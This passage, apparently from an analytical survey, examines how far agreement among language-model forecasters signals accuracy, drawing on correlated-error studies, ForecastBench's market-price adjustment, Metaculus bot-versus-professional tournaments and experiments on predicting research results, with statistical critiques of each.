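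When the models could read each other's answers and revise their own, the spread within teams of five fell by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. Agreement after discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate answers. The models were small and answered without extended reasoning, and stronger ones might do better.

### Shared training or hard questions?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that findings like those of Kim and colleagues depend on what counts as chance. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies.) A chance rate of one third assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be picked. But test questions often include a wrong option that looks right, and two models could both pick it even if they had nothing in common.

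Jo and colleagues therefore estimate how difficult each item is. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* is right on item *i* is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They treat each answer option as a separate item, so an especially tempting wrong option counts as a difficult item. They then check whether the models' errors still correlate after accounting for the estimates of θⱼ, dᵢ and aᵢ. On the HELM data, most of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

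This doesn't settle the matter, because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the method attributes the shared failure to the questions. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models and found almost no excess correlation, even though those models probably share much of their training. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the HELM models share errors beyond difficulty, but conclude that the Hugging Face models do, because those models form clusters that match who developed them.

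*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for part of the problem. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, the excess was about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike, by a measure based on text compression, and about 0.09 for the least alike. The prediction still assumes that whether one model is wrong on a question is unrelated to whether the other is, so some of this excess could come from hard questions.

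The cause of a shared error often makes no difference to someone relying on unanimity. In the earlier example, three solvers find a tenth of the questions hard. Their errors have no excess correlation by the standard of Jo and colleagues, because the solvers err independently given a question's difficulty. Yet when all three agree on one of the hard questions, they are usually wrong. A record on resolved questions would include such failures whether they came from difficulty or training.

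The remedy depends on why the models make the same errors. If the cause is similar training data, a panel with more varied training should help. If the questions are hard for any solver with the same information, new models will mostly repeat the old mistakes, and the panel needs better evidence instead.

It also matters when applying the record to questions that can't be checked. Trusting the panel less when its members disagree allows for difficulty on questions that the models find hard in different ways, but not on questions where they share a blind spot. When every model gets a question wrong, their agreement makes it look easy, and only a verified label would show that it is hard.

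## Language-model forecasters against human crowds

Forecasting questions suit a calibration set better than most test questions because their answers can be verified once the questions resolve. Researchers have also measured the accuracy of human crowds for years, which provides an established standard for judging a panel of models.

### Twelve models and 31 questions

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve language models with the people in a three-month tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the strongest, to open models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model for three forecasts on each of 31 yes/no questions and took the median of all the forecasts on a question as the models' consensus. The human consensus was the median forecast on Metaculus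 at about the same time, usually within two days of the question's opening. The tournament had 925 human forecasters, counting everyone who made at least one forecast.

The models' consensus had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human consensus 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). Both did better than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25.

A non-significant difference isn't evidence that two crowds are equally good, and 31 questions leave room for a large gap. Scores varied a lot between questions, with standard deviations of 0.12 for the models and 0.19 for the humans. The standard error of the difference is therefore

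√((0.12² + 0.19²) / 31) ≈ 0.04,

which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.07 in the models' favour to 0.09 in the humans' favour. The human crowd's whole advantage over answering 50% to everything was only 0.06. Schoenegger and colleagues did run a test for equivalence, which supported the claim that the crowds lay within 0.081 of each other, but they describe these bounds as quite wide. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 500 questions to narrow the interval to 0.02 on either side. (A comparison question by question would probably need fewer, because both crowds tend to do badly on the same questions.)

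GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the median of all twelve models, though this could easily be chance. The models leaned towards yes. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Taking a median can remove errors that differ from model to model, but not a lean that most of the models share.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 saw the human median and revised their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's forecast with the human median did slightly better (0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2). So the human crowd had useful information that the models lacked or had failed to use.

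### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a bolder claim. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to research described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

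The Institute's ForecastBench collects probabilities for yes/no questions that have not yet resolved. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Metaculus.

The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, say that the latest models have answered none of the same questions. A direct comparison of Brier scores would therefore be unfair if one set was easier, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's code and explains how it does this for market questions. If a forecaster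 gives probability *p*, the market price on the day forecasts are due is *q*, and the outcome *o* is 1 or 0, the adjusted score is

(p − o)² − (q − o)².

If the forecast is 90%, the market's probability is 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

This adjustment is fair only if beating the market is about equally hard on easy and difficult questions. Dominus found instead that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market's forecast is less certain. But reweighting the questions to correct for this had little effect on the comparison, changing the superforecasters' average from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

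On the combined ranking of dataset and market questions, the Institute could not distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. A one-sided test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As with the 31 questions, a high p-value does not prove equality. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus calculated in August that its adjusted score on those questions was −0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to −0.006. The superforecasters' interval was −0.035 to −0.002, based on only 57 resolved questions. The Institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

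Several of the leading systems combine forecasts. Cassi's system searches for recent information, obtains forecasts from several models and has another model study their reasoning before it produces a final probability. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described in January 2026, the forecasts came from o3 and GPT-5, both OpenAI models. xAI's entry at that time averaged eight forecasts from a single model, which is closer to repeated sampling than to a panel of different models. The Institute does not report how much accuracy either system gained from combining forecasts rather than from its search tools or its underlying model.

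Most criticism of the comparison concerns the human forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasts date from 2024, while AI systems keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and adds that the statistical extrapolation connecting the two sets of forecasts becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. A reader of an earlier Institute post complained instead that the benchmark favors humans, because it compares a single model with the median of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

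New human forecasts would address the complaint about age. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### The price in the prompt

Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters see the source market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and a model can do fairly well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

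Dominus calculated what copying would earn on ForecastBench's published scale, the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 50. In August 2026, a forecaster who always repeated the displayed price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both seem to have added something to the price. Most entries did not. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters passed when tested on their own. (Dominus had some justification for testing them separately, since others had already singled them out.)

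The benchmark also runs the same models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% to every question. The models in these runs lacked the tools that the leading systems use, so 51.5 probably understates how well a good system can forecast without the price. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some of their written explanations refer to it.

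A shared market price is a serious problem for anyone relying on agreement among models. If five models see a price of 36% and all answer close to 36%, they have mostly repeated one forecast five times. Their track record would also depend on having a good price to copy, and questions that nobody can check usually don't have one.

Some evidence suggests that better systems also rely on markets. In July 2026 the Financial Times tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, and, according to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market but no better. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but its business depends on such claims.

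### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on its spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. The bots are programs that gather information, put each question to one or more language models and submit a forecast without human help. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a given date.

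Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the platform, also answered 99 of the 297 questions. To form a team of ten bots, Metaculus ranked all the bots on the other questions and took the top ten. Choosing the bots that did best on the 99 shared questions would have rewarded luck. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

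Metaculus scored each question as

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the outcome / probability the professionals gave to it).

The score is zero when the bots and the professionals tie. If the bots gave an event an 80% chance, the professionals gave it 84%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.84), or about −4.9.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
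| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The interval around the spring estimate includes zero, but also a lead for the professionals of almost five points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

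The bots did best on numerical questions, averaging 3.47. They averaged −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions. These samples are too small to conclude much, but the differences are a reason not to assume that near-parity holds for every kind of question.

The professionals still looked much stronger individually, with nine of the ten finishing ahead of every bot on total score. But totals penalise bots that miss questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 questions and had a higher average score than six of the ten professionals, though the interval around its average was very wide.

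The format probably also helped individual professionals. They had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. Each professional's forecast could therefore draw on some of what the others knew, which may partly explain why the professionals led clearly as individuals but only narrowly as a team.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a smaller gap again in the next tournament. The bot team scored −0.26 (p = 0.94 for a difference from the professionals), but the change from spring could easily have been due to chance. Professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine.

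### When another forecaster stops helping

Metaculus also repeated the spring comparison with teams of different sizes. It ranked the bots on questions that the professionals had not answered, then added them to the team in that order. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team of four had the highest estimate, but the differences between these teams were too small to distinguish from noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at around fifty bots. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

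A simple calculation shows why the benefit runs out so soon. Suppose that *m* forecasters are equally good, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

As *m* grows, this falls from σ² towards ρσ². Two forecasters achieve half of the possible reduction, four achieve three quarters and ten achieve 90%, whatever the value of ρ. The correlation determines the size of the total reduction, so even a very large team gains little when its errors are closely correlated. Metaculus used medians and a logarithmic score, so the formula fits its results only roughly.

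Ten bots are also less varied than they might seem. Metaculus surveyed the bots' builders, and the ten best-placed respondents from outside Metaculus had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model to produce their final forecasts. Nine of them had used GPT-5.4. Many of the bots also combine several forecasts internally, so even the best single bot may be a small ensemble, and adding a second bot may help less than it would if each made only one forecast.

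Teams larger than ten did worse for a different reason. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each increase in size also lowered the team's average quality. A median is robust to a few bad forecasts, but not to a majority of them. The result therefore shows the risk of adding weak forecasters, as does the vote of fifteen models on Colombian law, which did worse than its best member. It doesn't show that a team of fifty equally good bots would do worse than a team of ten.

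Choosing a panel is harder for questions that cannot be checked. Metaculus could choose its ten bots because almost 200 other questions had resolved. Without such a record on similar questions, nobody would know when to stop adding members.

### An AI wins the cup

Metaculus also runs seasonal cups that people and bots enter together. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, took third place in the spring 2026 cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the summer cup, the first time an AI had won any of the cups. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours. It beat systems from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

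The win is weaker evidence than the contests with professionals. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and finishing first among hundreds depends partly on luck. The cup also awards the most points to forecasts that stay closest to the truth for longest, which should favour a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head contests.

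The questions in the cup resolve within about four months, so a win does not test forecasts over years. Skill may not carry over even to other short-term forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But it reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's election win would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Today's systems may have closed that gap, and the Institute's researchers were working on a new test. That earlier result is a discouraging precedent for the proposal to carry reliability from one set of questions to another, because conditional questions seem much closer to ordinary forecasts than questions about machine consciousness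 are.

### An accurate median is not the same as informative agreement

All the team contests measure the accuracy of an aggregate, regardless of how widely the forecasts behind it are spread. Suppose ten bots give probabilities between 78% and 82% on one question and between 55% and 97% on another, with a median of 80% on both. If both events happen, the two medians earn the same Brier score.

If the team is calibrated, a user can simply adopt its median forecast as their own confidence. The level of agreement would add information only if events with the same median happened more or less often depending on how closely the bots agreed. For example, events with a median of 80% might happen 80% of the time when the bots agreed closely but only 65% of the time when they did not. An average of −1.25 over 99 questions can't show whether such a difference exists.

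## What agreement among forecasting models says about the outcome

If forecasting models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is little more informative than a single model's forecast. Spiro (2026) concludes in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that three leading models share so many errors that using all three is barely better than using one.

### Three models or one oracle?

Spiro collected 568 yes/no questions that resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each. The models had each question's title and background but could not search for more. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors,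 with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

Many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered some answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27.1%) as probably leaked because all three models gave the actual outcome a probability above 95%. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78. This crude rule misses answers that only one model had seen and catches questions that were simply easy. The published Brier scores imply that Metaculus's human crowd scored about 0.04 on the flagged questions and 0.10 on the others, so many of the flagged questions were probably easy.

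The definition of error causes a bigger problem, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.4 and another always says 0.6. Their errors are −0.6 and −0.4 when an event happens, and 0.4 and 0.6 when it doesn't. The second error is always 0.2 higher than the first, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the forecasters lean in opposite directions and share no insight or bias about any question.

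This also happens with forecasters who know something. Suppose half of all events happen, and three forecasters each expect the right outcome 74% of the time, with independent mistakes. They say 74% when they expect the event and 26% when they don't, so they are calibrated. The errors in their probabilities have a correlation of 0.77, the same as Spiro's average, even though their mistakes are independent. When all three agree, they are right 0.74³ / (0.74³ + 0.26³) = 96% of the time.

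For forecasters of this kind, the error correlation is 4a(1 − a), where *a* is the share of questions each gets right:

| Each forecaster right | Error correlation | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 77% |
| 74% | 0.77 | 96% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 99.9% |

Mistakes are independent in every row, and the correlation still falls from 0.96 to 0.36 as the forecasters improve.

None of this shows that the real models err independently. They aren't calibrated, and their results on benchmarks give good reason to expect shared mistakes. But a correlation of 0.77 can't distinguish one oracle from three independent forecasters, so it can't support Spiro's estimate that the three are worth about 1.3 independent ones. (The usual formula, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) for *m* forecasters with error correlation ρ, gives 1.2.)

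Two comparisons would be more informative. One is the error correlation between people of similar accuracy who answered the same questions. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human crowds, but doesn't calculate a figure for these 568 questions, and a difference in accuracy could explain part of the gap. The other is the correlation between the models' forecasts, calculated separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it can't create a correlation. In the example with 74% accuracy, the result would be zero. The paper doesn't report this comparison either, although its data would allow it.

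A high correlation between models' forecasts, given the outcome, could come from shared evidence or shared bias. Two models that both know a party is ten points ahead in the polls will give similar forecasts because they have the same evidence, which may be perfectly good. Their two forecasts then provide about as much information as one, but their agreement isn't a sign of bias.

The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and the twelve models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested also tended to overestimate it. (A constant overestimate does not affect the correlation.) Spiro also found that, across five topics, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the human crowd before ChatGPT existed, and suggests that the models inherited human biases. But five topics are very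 few, and the shared outcomes could also raise this correlation. For example, only 16 of the technology questions dated from before ChatGPT, and if unusually few of those events happened, both people and models would appear biased towards yes.

Other studies used measures less exposed to this problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) correlated whether models' answers were right or wrong, instead of their signed errors. On questions about common misconceptions, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same small open model and 0.40 between different models. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of a prediction market's errors on the same questions.

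If the models were effectively a single forecaster, combining them would achieve very little. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest model on ForecastBench. They found at least one such pair in 11 of 16 groups of models, using weights learned from separate questions. They had 1,121 pairs to choose from, so a typical pair might not do as well. But correcting each model's calibration on its own generally couldn't explain the gains, so the weaker models seem to have contributed different information.

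In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found more overlap among the strongest models. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, then searched for the best team of five forecasts. On a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. They chose and scored the teams on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so these differences may be partly luck.

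### Five open models at chance

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for yes or no instead of a probability. Each of their five open models answered 100 forecasting questions 25 times. The researchers combined the 25 answers from one model, or all 125, in five ways:

- taking the majority answer
- taking the answer given with the highest stated confidence
- weighting votes by stated confidence
- weighting votes by how popular the models expected each answer to be
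- applying the "surprisingly popular" rule

Single answers to the forecasting questions were right 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Majority votes within each model were right 45% to 54% of the time, and no other rule was clearly better than guessing. With only 100 questions, the 95% intervals extend about ten points either way, so a modest benefit from voting could have gone unnoticed.

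On the common-sense questions, one model's single answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority vote was right only 41% of the time, which looks odd. A fault in how the study extracted or scored the answers could explain this, and seems at least as plausible as the right answer narrowly losing the vote on most questions. Votes that close would probably have made the most common answer change often when the researchers made sampling more random, but it changed in only 1.5% of cases.

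### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed the surprisingly popular rule in 2017 as a way to find the truth when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Eighty wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the group to say the same. The other 20 say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to say yes because the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually say yes, so no is more popular than predicted (20% instead of 8%). The rule therefore picks no, which is correct.

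The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted. It works because a minority knows the answer and expects the majority to get it wrong. Language models may not have such a minority. When one model answers the same question 25 times, the few dissenting answers are more likely to be noise than expertise. If different models share a misconception, none of them will predict that the others are mistaken. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were much better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was true.

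The rule was right 48% to 52% of the time on the forecasts. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it did so badly that reversing it gave 80% accuracy, but reversing it on the other tests did no better than chance. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on Humanity's Last Exam, but the per-model results don't show them. The test on single models was also imperfect, because models were asked how many language models would say yes, while the votes all came from one model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the poor result by proving that, under its assumptions, a reversed version of the rule does better on average than majority voting, which does better than the original.

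### Agreement with nothing to agree about

Models could agree because they know the same facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ruled this out by having models pick one of four letters in response to each of 10,000 strings of random characters. Agreement between some pairs of models reached a kappa of 0.35. If both models in such a pair used the four letters equally often, they would have matched on about 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance.

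Kappa already corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so the models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Models with no information about a question may therefore still agree more often than chance would predict. The control doesn't show how much these shared tendencies affect agreement when the models do have relevant evidence.

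The result on Humanity's Last Exam needs more caution. The 5.7% accuracy is two correct answers out of 35, and the benchmark's questions were chosen because strong models had failed them. If a panel is right on 70% of hard yes/no questions and someone keeps only the 30% it gets wrong, its accuracy on those is zero, however reliable its agreement was on the full set. Newer models score far below 50% on such a set only if they repeat the mistakes of the models used to select it, so the result is strong evidence of shared errors. It is poor evidence of how often agreement is wrong on hard questions that weren't selected this way.

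### Why tournament bots do better

Results at chance are hard to square at first with bots that nearly match professional forecasters. Search is probably the most important difference. The models in the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues saw only a question about events after their training, whereas tournament bots can read the latest news. Spiro's models couldn't search either, and without the flagged questions GPT-4o and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.242 and 0.248, barely better than answering 50% every time. (Removing the questions that all three models got right makes these scores too pessimistic.)

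The tournament bots also used much stronger models and could give probabilities. A forced yes-or-no choice loses information, because probabilities of 10% and 45% both become "no". It also makes skill hard to detect. If every event in a test has a 60% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will be right only 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing over 100 questions.

But search can also make models agree, because they find the same sources. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, which searched the web and forecast all 104 matches. All four models rated the same result (win, draw or loss) most likely in 96 matches. Their individual scores imply that these unanimous picks were right in 63 to 68 of the 96, or about two thirds. Each model was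 right in 65% to 68% of all matches, so unanimity was almost no help in deciding which picks to trust.

The models mostly reproduced the betting odds. Their probabilities of a win for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, even though Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts. In the eight matches where one model dissented, the odds were close to even, so disagreement identified matches that the odds already showed were uncertain.

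### Does a narrow spread mean a small error?

The spread among forecasts measures exactly how much averaging helps. If *o* is the outcome, then for any set of forecasts, as Aitchison and colleagues explain,

(average forecast − o)² = average of (forecast − o)² − average of (forecast − average forecast)².

The last term is the spread. Suppose two models forecast 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, while the average forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the two errors average 0.65 and the average forecast has an error of 0.64. Averaging the forecasts lowers the error by 0.01 either way, so we can't use the formula to predict whether the forecast will turn out to be right. We need resolved questions to learn whether a wide spread tends to come with large errors.

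Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested this on 928 forecasts of price changes over about three months, mostly for shares. The forecasts came from iPulse AI, an investment platform whose developer Ramdowar founded. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini made the forecasts, and Ramdowar grouped the configurations into seven equally weighted "frameworks". The table compares the panel's average error, in percentage points, with that of a forecaster who always predicts no change in price.

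| Disagreement among the seven | Panel's error | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second quarter | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The panel's error doubles from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, but this is weak evidence for trusting agreement because the error of predicting no change doubles too. The configurations agreed more about assets whose prices moved less, and past price swings already showed which assets those were. After Ramdowar adjusted for past swings and a few other factors, disagreement had no clear relationship with error.

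The seven frameworks were no better at predicting the direction of the price when they agreed on it. When Ramdowar used the direction that most frameworks chose, it was right 53% of the time when at least six agreed and 54% when fewer did. The sign of their average forecast was right 53% of the time when at least six agreed, compared with 44% when fewer did. That gap came from averaging, which lets one extreme forecast outweigh several small ones when the frameworks are split.

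This panel had almost no skill. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.03 with actual returns, and its average error was slightly higher than that of predicting no change. Agreement might be more informative in a better panel, or in one with models from several companies. Still, the comparison with a simple baseline is worth copying, because without one, models can appear reliable only because the questions were easy.

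*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. A model's Brier score tended to be worse when its repeated forecasts varied more, though the relationship weakened where they varied most. This variation predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence.

How extreme the forecasts were may explain part of the pattern. A calibrated forecast of probability *p* has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%. Forecasts near 0 or 100% also have less room to vary. A narrow spread could therefore predict a good score even if it gave a user no information beyond the probability itself.

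A fair test would compare questions with the same median forecast and different spreads. None of these studies does this for a panel of different models. The test would also need about 270 resolved questions with medians near 80% to reliably detect the difference in the earlier example, between 80% and 65%. Metaculus's whole spring tournament had 297 scored questions, with medians of every size.

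Disagreement can still be a useful prompt for more research. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which a supervising model examines conflicting forecasts and looks for information that would resolve the disagreement. The paper reports meaningful gains in accuracy. The final forecast may be better, but any agreement after this step no longer comes from separate answers, so it should be recorded apart from agreement among the original forecasts.

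## Predicting experiments before their results are known

Most experiments have no betting market, so models that agree about a result can't all be copying the same odds. Recent news also rarely helps them predict the result. If the models agree and are right, their agreement probably reflects knowledge of the subject.

### The sealed design

In a sealed test, researchers record the models' predictions before the results exist, or at least before anyone has published them, and score the predictions later. As with forecasts, most studies avoid the wait by asking a model, without web access, to predict results that came out after its training data end. Forecasts recorded before the target papers appear would be stronger evidence, as *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) acknowledges about its own results.

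Sealing the results prevents models from recalling them. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute. Publication dates are also an imperfect seal, because findings can become public before the paper does. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models forecast results from *preregistrations*, the plans researchers file publicly before a study. Findings from some of the candidate studies had already appeared in seminar abstracts, slides or press coverage, sometimes before the paper itself. Vivalt excluded every paper with such a disclosure, and the models recalled results from some of the excluded papers.

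Sealing doesn't correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Suppose 80% of published experiments find the effect they tested for. A model that always predicts an effect will be right 80% of the time without using any information about the experiments. Five such models would always agree, and a reader calibrating on their record would put 80% confidence in their agreement, even though they were wrong about every experiment that found no effect.

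### Survey experiments and altered abstracts

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects measured in 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how such a sample would respond under each condition, and the difference between conditions was taken as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

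The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, reports that the predicted effects were systematically too large. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the results. If three treatments change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the actual effect. A user could trust the model's ranking of the treatments but not its estimates of how large their effects are. Open-weight models' predictions also correlated well with the results, but that doesn't show whether different models were wrong about the same experiments.

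*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) used a different test, BrainBench. Each item pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy with altered findings. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real, and a model's choice was the version to which it assigned a higher probability. Models were right 81% of the time and neuroscientists 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Both models and neuroscientists were more accurate when they were more confident.

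A model gains little here by always predicting an effect, because both versions of the abstract report findings. But the altered version may contain other clues. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench, so success may not require anything like a scientist's reasoning. Two models could agree on an abstract because they both respond to the same quirk of wording.

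### Which research idea will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could predict which of two methods in an AI paper had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after the model's training data ended. The model was right on 77% of those pairs.

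Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won.

They also report that models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. That conclusion may be too harsh, because they asked each question twice with the order of the methods reversed and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would be right on both only 25% of the time, so a model that scores near 50% could have some skill but often contradict itself.

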